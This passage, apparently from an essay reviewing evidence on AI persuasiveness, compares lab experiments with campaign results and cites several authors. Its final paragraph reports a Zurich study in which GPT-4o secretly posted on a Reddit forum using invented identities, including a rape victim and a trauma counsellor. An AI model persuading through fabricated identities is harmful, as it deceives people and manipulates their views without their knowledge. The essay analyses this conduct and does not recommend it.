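The largest difference from ordinary life is probably that participants had to pay attention. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that when one American campaign targeted voters with an AI chatbot, only 1.7 percent replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by 14 points, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for persuasion studies hold their views less firmly than others. However, he cites experiments before national elections in the United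 States, Canada and Poland in which AI moved voters several times further than typical political advertisements do.

Linch gives such real-world evidence more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI's broad persuasive ability lies between that of an average person and an average professional. Broad persuasion includes starting movements, building relationships and getting people's attention, which a 14-minute chat can't measure. AI has not been compared with the best people at these tasks, so there is no estimate of the headroom.

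Experiments can also make AI look weaker than it is, because ethical rules limit what researchers may let it do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. According to Linch, contractors who rated GPT-4o's written arguments placed it at about the 78th percentile of users on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Some of its accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the lies helped. But honest persuaders may have a much lower ceiling than those willing to lie.
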